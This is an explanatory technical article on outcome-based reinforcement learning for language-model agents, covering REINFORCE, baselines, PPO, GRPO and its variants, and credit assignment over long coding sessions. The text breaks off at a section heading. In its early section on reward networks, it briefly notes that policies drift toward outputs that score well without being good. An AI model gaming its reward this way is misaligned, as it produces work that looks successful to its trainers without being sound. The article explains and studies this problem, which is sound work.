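# Outcome-based reinforcement learning for LLM agents: how one final reward assigns credit, and whether it teaches new solutions

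## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each finished attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method only works for tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. The model is not shown a solution, and the basic form of the method does not grade the steps along the way.

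A language model writes text in tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them to make the model better at predicting text that people have written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adjusts them according to whether the model's own output completed the task.

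### A coding agent and its tests

Our running example is a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to fix bugs in real Python projects. Each task starts with a written description of the bug. The model writes a command, such as one to search the files, open a file or replace some lines in it. The computer runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing its next command. The attempt ends when the model issues a "submit" command, and a test suite that the model cannot see then runs on the changed code.

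In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over what to write or do next, given everything in the attempt so far. A *turn* is the text and command the model produces before the computer responds. A *trajectory* is the complete attempt, from the bug description to the submission, including the computer's responses. A maths problem has only one turn, because nothing outside the model responds.

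The program that does the checking is the *verifier*, and the number it gives to the whole trajectory is the *outcome reward*. For the coding agent, the reward is 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. (Golubev and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward when an attempt took too many turns.) The exact number is up to the designer, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used 10 for a correct answer. Its verifiers were simple. For school maths problems, a script extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the known answer.

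A verifier like that checks only the final result, so it also rewards lucky guesses. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to school maths problems that a model rarely got right. Of 25 such problems that an RLVR-trained model had solved, 23 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning behind it, so lucky guesses explained few of the solved problems in that sample.

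Earlier reinforcement learning for language models scored each response with a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. The main reason for dropping such networks on reasoning tasks, given in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is that in long training runs the policy drifts towards outputs that score well with the network without being good. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a network's score to the verifier's and got noisier results than with the verifier alone.

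The *starting model* is the model as it was before RLVR. Papers often call it the "base model", which suggests it has only been pretrained, but it has often had further training. Golubev and colleagues, for example, began with a general instruction-following model that fixed 11% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, and often got the format of its commands wrong. They first trained it to imitate 6,548 of its own successful trajectories, which raised its score to about 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. Their headline figure is the rise from 11% to 39%, but about nine points of that came before any reinforcement learning. The initial training matters because an agent that never passes the tests gets no reward to learn from.

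### From a score to an update

In pretraining, one can calculate how a tiny change in any parameter would change the prediction error, and then move every parameter in the helpful direction. A test suite offers nothing of the kind. It returns 0 or 1, and there is no formula connecting the parameters to the result. *Policy-gradient* methods get around this by changing how probable each attempt is, which does depend on the parameters in a known way. The oldest of them for neural networks is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. The recipe is to sample some attempts, score them, and raise the log-probability of what the model did in proportion to the reward minus a reference value:

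$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\,(R(\tau)-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\tau$ is one trajectory with reward $R(\tau)$. The $t$-th token the model wrote is $a_t$, and $h_t$ is everything before it. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The factor in front, $R(\tau)-b$, sets how far to move them and whether to move along that direction or against it. The reference value $b$ is called the *baseline*.

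The logarithm comes from using a sample to estimate how to raise the average reward. The average reward is a sum over all possible trajectories of each one's probability times its reward. The tests fix the rewards, so training can only change the probabilities. An exact calculation would work out how to make each possible trajectory more probable, weight that change by the trajectory's reward, and add up the results. There are far too many trajectories for this, so training uses a sample. Probable trajectories appear in the sample more often, and dividing each trajectory's change in probability by its probability corrects for this. A change in probability divided by the probability is the change in its logarithm.

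The logarithm also turns a product into a sum. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and the computer's replies, so its logarithm has a separate term for each. The terms for the replies drop out of the update because changing the model's parameters does not change how the computer responds to a given command. Only the terms for the model's tokens remain, so computing the update does not require knowing how the file system works.

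### Why subtract a baseline?

Suppose the agent tries to fix the same bug ten times and passes the tests three times. With no baseline, the update makes the three successful attempts more likely, and the seven failures have no effect. Subtracting a baseline of 0.3, the average reward, gives each success a weight of +0.7 and each failure −0.3, so the update also makes the failures less likely. This difference between the reward and the expected reward is the simplest version of the *advantage*.

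Subtracting the same baseline $b$ from every reward changes the update from each trajectory but not the average update, because probabilities add up to one. One trajectory can only gain probability that others lose, so if every sampled trajectory were reinforced equally, the updates would cancel out on average. In symbols, the average of $\nabla\log P$ is $\sum P\,(\nabla P/P)=\sum\nabla P=\nabla 1=0$, so the baseline's contribution to the average update, which is this quantity multiplied by $b$ with a minus sign, is also zero.

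This argument needs a baseline that does not depend on the attempt being scored. *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out*, a variant described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), meets this condition exactly by using the average reward of the *other* attempts at the same task. In the example, the baseline is 2/9 for each success and 3/9 for each failure, which gives weights of about +0.78 and −0.33. Using the average of all ten attempts instead makes each weight a tenth smaller but does not change the direction of the update.

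Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy. Suppose the whole attempt comes down to one choice between editing file A, which fixes the bug, and file B, which doesn't. The agent picks each half the time, and a single parameter controls the choice, with higher values favouring A. Under the usual logistic formula, the log-probability gradient is +0.5 when the agent picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. Without a baseline, picking A gives an update of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and picking B gives 0 × −0.5 = 0. The average, 0.25, is correct, but no single attempt produces it. With a baseline of 0.5, picking A gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and picking B gives (0 − 0.5) × −0.5 = 0.25, so every attempt produces the correct update. With a real policy, a good baseline removes only part of the noise. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the rewards themselves vary as much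 as before, and only the gradient estimate becomes steadier.

Under suitable conditions, the baseline that minimises noise is the expected reward on that particular task, according to *BASIS* (2026). This value isn't known in advance, and much of the difference between training algorithms is in how they estimate it. A running average of all rewards so far takes little computation, and *Back to Basics* (2024) describes it as a strong option for a baseline with no parameters of its own. But it applies the same baseline to easy and hard bugs. If the agent fixes one bug 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, a shared baseline of about 0.48 strongly reinforces every routine success on the easy one. To get a better estimate, PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, while GRPO compares several attempts at each task. Both methods take more computation.

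### Which step deserved the credit?

In the formula, the factor $R(\tau)-b$ stands outside the sum over tokens. Every token in the trajectory gets the same weight, whatever it contributed.

Suppose an agent edits the wrong file at turn 3, notices at turn 20, undoes the edit, finds the real fault and passes the tests. The update makes the wrong edit more likely along with the recovery. In another attempt, the agent takes thirty sensible steps and then breaks the code with a careless last edit, and the update makes every step less likely. Both cases illustrate the *credit-assignment problem*, which is to work out which tokens or turns caused the final result and change their probabilities accordingly. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action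 influences an outcome.

With unlimited attempts, equal weights would do no harm, because wrong edits would turn up more often in failures than in successes and the updates would discourage them on average. With finite attempts, the updates are noisy, and how much the noise hurts depends on the number of attempts and on how many tokens share each score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts an easy maths solution at about 500 tokens and a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. In one setup for coding agents, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Golubev and colleagues trained their own agent with equal weights but still named the practice as a source of noisy and inefficient updates.

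### From maths problems to agents

Most of the components of RLVR are older than the name. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources. It sampled 64 answers to each question and compared them with one another. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. This was not quite RLVR because a learned network scored the answers.

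Lambert and colleagues named the method in November 2024. They replaced the learned reward model with a verification function and used PPO to train on roughly 30,000 maths and instruction-following prompts. They acknowledged that earlier work had done the same for maths alone. The gains were modest. On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

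In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed what the method could do at scale. DeepSeek-AI used GRPO to train a model that had only been pretrained, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew much longer during training, although the rewards did not depend on length.

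Work on multi-turn agents had begun by early 2024 and, according to Zhang, grew rapidly in 2025. Results for coding agents varied considerably. Golubev and colleagues compared their agent with two others that had also learned without a stronger model as teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE improved from 23.0% to 42.2%, while SkyRL's agent improved only from 18.0% to 21.6%.

Zhang wrote in 2026 that reinforcement learning for language models "increasingly relies on sparse outcome rewards". The survey covers papers up to July 31, 2026 and includes 56 methods for assigning credit better. Of these, 31 deal at least partly with agents, 21 with single-response reasoning and 4 with groups of agents. These counts of research papers show that agents have become the larger part of this research, but they don't measure what share of commercial models gets this training.

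That research addresses two questions. The first is how a single score can guide an attempt that is tens of thousands of tokens long, and what gets lost as attempts grow longer. The second is whether the model learns to solve tasks it could not solve before, or becomes more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Shao and colleagues found an early hint that the gain is in reliability. Reinforcement learning improved the answer their model gave most often, but not the chance that at least one of its many answers was right. Golubev and colleagues' results with the coding agent suggest that it learned to solve new tasks. During reinforcement learning, the share of bugs it fixed at least once in ten attempts rose from 43.0% to 58.4%. However, the starting model might have fixed the same bugs if it had been given a few hundred attempts.

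## How do PPO and GRPO turn one score into an update for every token?

REINFORCE gives every token in an attempt the same weight, the reward minus a baseline. PPO and GRPO build on that formula, and both limit how far a single batch of attempts can move the policy in nearly the same way. They differ in how they estimate the advantage. PPO uses a second network to predict the reward from any point in an attempt, so the advantage can change from token to token, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

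### PPO: several updates from one batch

Generating attempts is expensive, especially for an agent that has to run commands and wait for test suites. REINFORCE uses each batch of attempts for one update only, because its formula assumes that the current policy produced them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, makes several updates from the same batch. To do so it tracks how much each token's probability has changed since the batch was generated:

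$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and $h_t$ is again everything in the attempt before token $a_t$. The ratio starts at 1. A value of 1.2 means the token has become 20% more likely.

The simplest objective multiplies this ratio by the token's estimated advantage $\hat A_t$. While the ratio is still 1, the gradient is exactly the REINFORCE gradient. The trouble starts with later updates, because nothing stops the optimiser from pushing the ratio further and further on the strength of the same few attempts. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored this version at −0.39, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result for each task. With the following *clipped* objective, the score was 0.82:

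$$L^{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The best setting for $\varepsilon$ in that test was 0.2. With this setting, if a token had probability 0.50 when the batch was generated and its advantage is positive, the objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.60 and is flat beyond that. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.40.

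The minimum corrects tokens whose probability has moved in the wrong direction. This can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update meant for one token also shifts others. Suppose our token has a positive advantage but its probability has fallen to 0.30. Clipping alone would leave it with no gradient to raise that probability again. The minimum selects the unclipped term instead, which still has a gradient that raises it.

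Because parameters are shared, a token can also end up past 0.60 despite the clipping. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio but not the ratio itself.

### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

PPO computes advantages using a *critic*, a network that predicts the final reward from what has happened so far. Its prediction just before token $a_t$ is $V(h_t)$. For the coding agent, this is the predicted chance that the tests will pass, given the bug description and all the commands and outputs up to that point. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy by reducing the squared error between the critic's predictions and the rewards that followed.

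The standard way to turn these predictions into advantages comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the change in the prediction at each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The reward $r_t$ arrives immediately after token $t$. If a verifier scores only the finished attempt, $r_t$ is zero for every token except the last. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\lambda$ makes later changes in the prediction count for less. Both lie between 0 and 1.

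With both set to 1 and a single reward $R$ after the last token $T$, the sum collapses:

$$\hat A_t=\big[V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)\big]+\big[V(h_{t+2})-V(h_{t+1})\big]+\dots+\big[R-V(h_T)\big]=R-V(h_t)$$

Every prediction in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the REINFORCE weight with a baseline that changes during the attempt.

In the example of the agent that edits the wrong file, recovers and passes the tests, suppose each turn is one step and the critic predicts a 30% chance of success before the wrong edit and 10% after it. With $\lambda=1$, the edit gets an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 because the attempt eventually succeeded. With $\lambda=0$, only the immediate change in the prediction counts, so the edit gets 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. This is the credit we would want, but it depends on the critic recognising the mistake. If the prediction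 stayed at 30%, the edit would get zero.

The choice of $\lambda$ trades noise against bias. With $\lambda=1$, the update is right on average even if the critic is poor, but it is noisy because the result also reflects everything that happened after the token. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise. Schulman and colleagues showed in the 2015 paper that lowering $\lambda$ introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas lowering $\gamma$ introduces bias even with a perfect critic. They considered bias worse than noise because more data does not remove it.

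Their experiments were on simulated walking robots, and a $\lambda$ slightly below 1 has a quite different effect over thousands of tokens. Suppose $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$. The final reward enters the sum only through the last $\delta$, so its direct weight shrinks by 5% with each token of distance from the end. The weight is about 0.6% at a distance of a hundred tokens and effectively zero at a thousand ($0.95^{1000}\approx5\times10^{-23}$).

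The update for an early token therefore depends almost entirely on how the critic's prediction changes over the next few dozen tokens. The test result still influences this update indirectly, by training the critic whose predictions set the advantages. In an attempt of 131,000 tokens, all but the last few hundred depend on the critic in this way.

Shao and colleagues noted that it is difficult to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. The critic is also typically about as large as the policy, so training with one requires much more memory and computation. They designed GRPO to work without a critic.

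### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same task

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a *group* of $G$ attempts at the same task and scores each one. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token the agent generates in attempt $i$ then gets the same $\hat A_i$, which is *uniform credit*. As in REINFORCE, the update excludes the environment's replies. *ReSkill* (2026), which trains agents with GRPO, does this by masking them out.

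Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at a bug and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The table shows other cases.

| Successes out of 8 | Reward minus mean (success / failure) | Divided by standard deviation (success / failure) |
|---|---|---|
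| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$. Some implementations, including the one in *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), divide by $G-1$ instead, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller.

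The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so a single success among seven failures strongly affects the policy, as does a single failure among seven successes. The scale of the reward makes no difference, so scoring failures −1 instead of 0 gives the same advantages.

GRPO inserts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective:

$$\mathcal J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\right]$$

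$L_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt $i$. The last term, explained below, penalizes moving away from a reference model. In their experiments, Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 when they computed the gradient, and the clipping had no effect.

### Groups in which every attempt gets the same score

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.

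This happens often on hard tasks. If the agent fixes a bug 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 66% chance of containing no success. Sampling 64 attempts, as Shao and colleagues did, lowers that chance to about 4%. If the agent fixes the bug only 1% of the time, about half of the groups of 64 still contain no success.

A group tied on correctness can also do harm if the reward includes anything else. *EFRame* (2025) points out that small extra terms, such as a length penalty, then determine the advantages alone. Suppose all eight attempts fail and one also loses 0.01 for being too long. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this difference, giving the long attempt an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38. The update then reinforces seven failed attempts because they were shorter. *EFRame* used plain 0-or-1 rewards wherever possible for this reason.

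### Two normalisations and the case for removing them

The factor $1/L_i$ in the objective averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token in a longer attempt gets a smaller share of the advantage. If two failed attempts both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. Among successes, the same division favours short answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this averaging teaches a model to make its wrong answers longer.

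Liu and colleagues argued that this averaging may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1's responses grew steadily during training. Many had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths with GRPO and with a corrected version, *Dr. GRPO* ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant instead of by the length of each response. Responses grew at first with both methods, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

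Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all five also divided the loss by response length, although PPO's published formula does not.

In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it trained on wrong answers as well as right ones. The effect can be small, at least early on. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school maths problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. The sample was only 100 problems, so the figure for wrong answers comes from few cases.

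Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so its advantages are the values in the middle column of the table. Liu and colleagues objected that dividing gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes such questions as getting larger advantages than questions the model gets right half the time.

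That is true of the rare outcome in a group but not of the group as a whole. Under GRPO, the absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 in a group with one success and 8 in a group with four. Without dividing by the standard deviation, they add up to 1.75 and 4. The evenly split group has the most influence either way, but the division narrows the relative gap.

*DisCO* (2025) also treats the remaining difference in question weights as a bias. Dr. GRPO still weights a question with success rate $p$ by $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero for very hard questions. This weight follows from maximising the average success rate across questions, so Dr. GRPO is unbiased with respect to that goal. Someone who mainly wants progress on the hardest questions has reason to prefer a different weighting.

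### DAPO

DeepSeek reported 47% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that training the same model with plain GRPO reached only 30%. With a series of changes, it reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

One change in DAPO is to raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability. DAPO reports that the attempts in a group became nearly identical as training went on, and attributes this partly to the upper limit. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. A token with probability 0.01 has a limit of 0.012. Common choices can therefore become near-certain in a single round, while rare ones rise slowly. With the higher limit, a token that rose as far as allowed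 in every round would go from 1% to 50% in about 16 rounds instead of 22. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push token probabilities to zero.

With *dynamic sampling*, DAPO discards tied groups, in which all attempts passed or all failed, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Otherwise the useful part of each batch would shrink during training, as the model learns to solve more of the questions on every attempt. Discarding groups means generating more attempts per update, but DAPO still reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling than without it, partly because the longest responses take up most of the generation time.

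DAPO also averages over all the tokens in a group together, so a token counts the same in a short response as in a long one. The original setup scored responses that hit the length limit as failures, which punished sound reasoning for being unfinished. DAPO first left these responses out of the update, and later added a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit of 20,480.

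They added the changes one at a time:

| Training setup (each row adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Leaving out cut-off responses | 36% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Gradual length penalty | 41% |
| Averaging over all tokens | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but the size of each gain may depend on which changes were already in place. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two points means little, even with 32 runs per problem. The overall rise from 30% to 50% is much harder to dismiss, and it shows that details like these can lead to very different results for two teams that both say they used GRPO.

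### The KL penalty

The term $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$ in GRPO's objective penalises the policy for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. GRPO estimates it at each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current policy give to that token. The estimate is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. A token that has doubled in probability costs 0.19, and one that has halved costs 0.31. Shao and colleagues multiplied these costs by $\beta=0.04$. In a tied group, the penalty is the only part of the objective that still has an effect, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

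PPO for language models usually subtracts a similar penalty from the reward at every token. In that case the reward is no longer purely terminal, and the critic has to predict the penalties as well. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective, which keeps the advantages simple. (The 2017 PPO paper also tested a KL penalty, but that one measured the distance from the policy before the update, as an alternative to clipping. It scored between 0.62 and 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping.)

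The penalty became standard when rewards came from learned networks, because it kept the policy close to the kind of text those networks could score reliably. Liu and colleagues argued that a rule-based verifier avoids this problem because it is just as accurate on unfamiliar text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. The DAPO team also dropped it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

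### Which versions do people use in 2026?

GRPO is the usual starting point. *G3PO* (2026) says it has succeeded PPO as the most widely adopted method, and Zhong and colleagues call it the de facto method for training agents over long tasks. Researchers also combine components from different GRPO variants. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (July 2026), a study of web agents, used Dr. GRPO's mean-only advantage with DAPO's clipping limits and made the KL penalty optional.

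Research papers differ on whether they use the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve maths problems with tools, left it out. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), which trains a model to write low-level code for AI chips, kept it and raised the upper clipping limit. The largest developers may do something else.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a newer variant, uses a ratio based on the likelihood of the whole response, adjusted for length (*UP*, 2026). This amounts to a geometric average of the token ratios. For agents, GSPO therefore makes one clipping decision per trajectory instead of one per token (*Environments as Scaffold*, 2026). The average stays much closer to 1 than the individual ratios do, so the clipping limits have to be far tighter. *MechVQA* (2026), which trained a model to read mechanical drawings,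 used limits of 0.0003 and 0.0004 for GSPO, whereas DAPO uses 0.2 and 0.28.

Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO all still compute one advantage per attempt and give it to every token.

### Does GRPO score individual steps after all?

In one sense, GRPO assigns credit more finely than it appears to. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) starts from the fact that several attempts in a group may begin with the same tokens. Those tokens then receive an update from each attempt, and the updates combine.

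Suppose that in the group with two successes in eight, four attempts open with the same command, and both successes are among them. The tokens of that command get +1.73 twice and −0.58 twice, an average of +0.58. This equals the success rate of the attempts that began with the command, minus the success rate of the whole group, divided by the group's standard deviation, or (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 0.58. If only one of the four had succeeded, the updates would have cancelled out, as they should for an opening that did no better than average.

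Sullivan and Koller proved that, for any group, GRPO's update is identical to one that scores each shared stretch of tokens by the average reward of the attempts containing it. A system that scores intermediate steps is called a *process reward model*.

The proof assumes that every token in the group carries the same weight, as in DAPO, and that there is only one update per batch, so the ratios are all 1 and clipping has no effect. The original division by response length breaks the first assumption because it gives the same token more weight in a short attempt than in a long one, so the equality no longer holds exactly.

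How much this matters depends on how much the attempts overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with six attempts per group, and all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some overlap. But two attempts that share only their first word can be enough for a group to count, so the share of tokens inside shared openings is a better measure. That share rose sharply as accuracy levelled off, which is consistent with the model's attempts becoming more alike.

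The same analysis led to a modified algorithm, λ-GRPO (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in PPO). In GRPO, an opening that many attempts share gets an update from each of them, so a poor average result can suppress it strongly even if one of those attempts was the best in the group. λ-GRPO divides each token's update by the number of attempts that share that token. Without a KL penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% on five maths benchmarks after training with λ-GRPO, compared with 48.4% with GRPO and 51.8% before training. In one of the four comparisons, λ-GRPO's average was slightly lower than GRPO's. Some of the benchmarks are small, with standard errors of 6 to 9 points, and both models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. In principle, the division also introduces some bias, because repeated updates to shared openings are part of what makes the ordinary gradient correct on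 average.

Once two attempts diverge, the hidden scoring ends. Every later token that belongs to only one attempt gets that attempt's final result, as uniform credit implies. Agents can diverge very early. If one attempt reads file A and then file B, and another reads B and then A, both end up with the same information but share no tokens after the first file name. Some methods compare attempts that pass through the same state, and Zhong and colleagues similarly point out that such overlaps can become rare in open-ended tasks with many turns.

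## Why is credit harder to assign over many turns?

A long maths answer and a long coding session can both run to tens of thousands of tokens. In both cases, GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. The coding session is harder to learn from because much of what decides its result happens outside the model's own text.

A model answering a maths question can see its whole situation, which consists of the question and what it has written so far. An agent sees only part of its situation, so *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models agent tasks as *partially observed*. For example, a web agent can read the source code of the current page but not the database behind it. The replies an agent receives can also be random. A search engine may return different results for the same query, and some tests fail only occasionally.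 The same command can therefore lead to success in one attempt and failure in another, with nothing in the transcript to explain why.

Agents' attempts are also longer. Zhang puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns, and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025. The coding setup mentioned earlier has about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn. Credit assignment has to identify which turns mattered, and then which tokens within them. Summarising old turns saves space but doesn't make this easier, because the task still requires the same number of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines this number as the task's horizon, which doesn't depend on how much of the record the model can read at once.

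A single turn can also be partly right. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that had to remove a song from every playlist. It had already seen the song on two playlists, but its code stored only one playlist per song, so it removed the song from one and lost track of the other. In that turn, the agent made progress but discarded information it needed for the task. A single reward for the whole attempt can't separate the progress from the mistake.

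### A task where every turn has to be right

*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct action can earn a different final reward each time, because any later mistake can make the attempt fail. As a simple model, suppose a task has $T$ turns, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.95 regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The success rate is then $0.95^T$, which falls exponentially as $T$ grows.

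| Turns | Attempts that succeed | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Right turns in an average failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99.9% | 8.8 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 47% | 47.3 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4.6% | 95.0 |

At 50 turns, more than half of the groups of attempts contain no success, so their rewards give GRPO no training signal. At 100 turns, about 95% of groups contain no success. When a 50-turn group does contain a success, GRPO makes all 50 turns of each failed attempt less likely, even though about 47 of them were right.

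This model is pessimistic because real agents can often undo a mistake, as the coding agent did in the earlier example. Raising the success rate per turn from 95% to 99% also raises the success rate on the 100-turn task to 37%. A small improvement in each turn can therefore take a task from almost no successes to many, but training needs some successes to produce that improvement.

### Why does uniform credit still work on average?

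At turn 20 of the 50-turn task, every successful attempt takes the right action, but only 94.6% of failed attempts do. The right action is therefore slightly more common among the successes.

An attempt with the right action at turn 20 succeeds 8.1% of the time, and an attempt with the wrong one never does. Subtracting the overall success rate of 7.7% as a baseline gives the right action an average weight of +0.004 and the wrong one −0.077. Both have the correct sign, even though most of the right actions in the training data come from failed attempts. But the +0.004 is an average of individual weights of +0.92 for successes and −0.08 for failures, so it takes many attempts to detect.

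Some turns make no difference to the result. Once a coding agent has decided to look at a failing test, it can run the whole suite, run that one test or read a saved log, and its chance of fixing the bug stays about the same. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call such turns *routine* and the others *critical*. They proved that uniform credit adds nothing to the average update at a strictly routine turn, where every available action leads to the same distribution of rewards. The actions all get the same average weight, so their updates cancel out on average, just as a baseline's contribution does.

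The updates to routine actions cancel only on average. In any single attempt, training reinforces whichever routine action the agent happened to take if the attempt passes and discourages it if the attempt fails. A perfect critic would give that action an advantage of zero every time.

### How the noise grows with the number of turns

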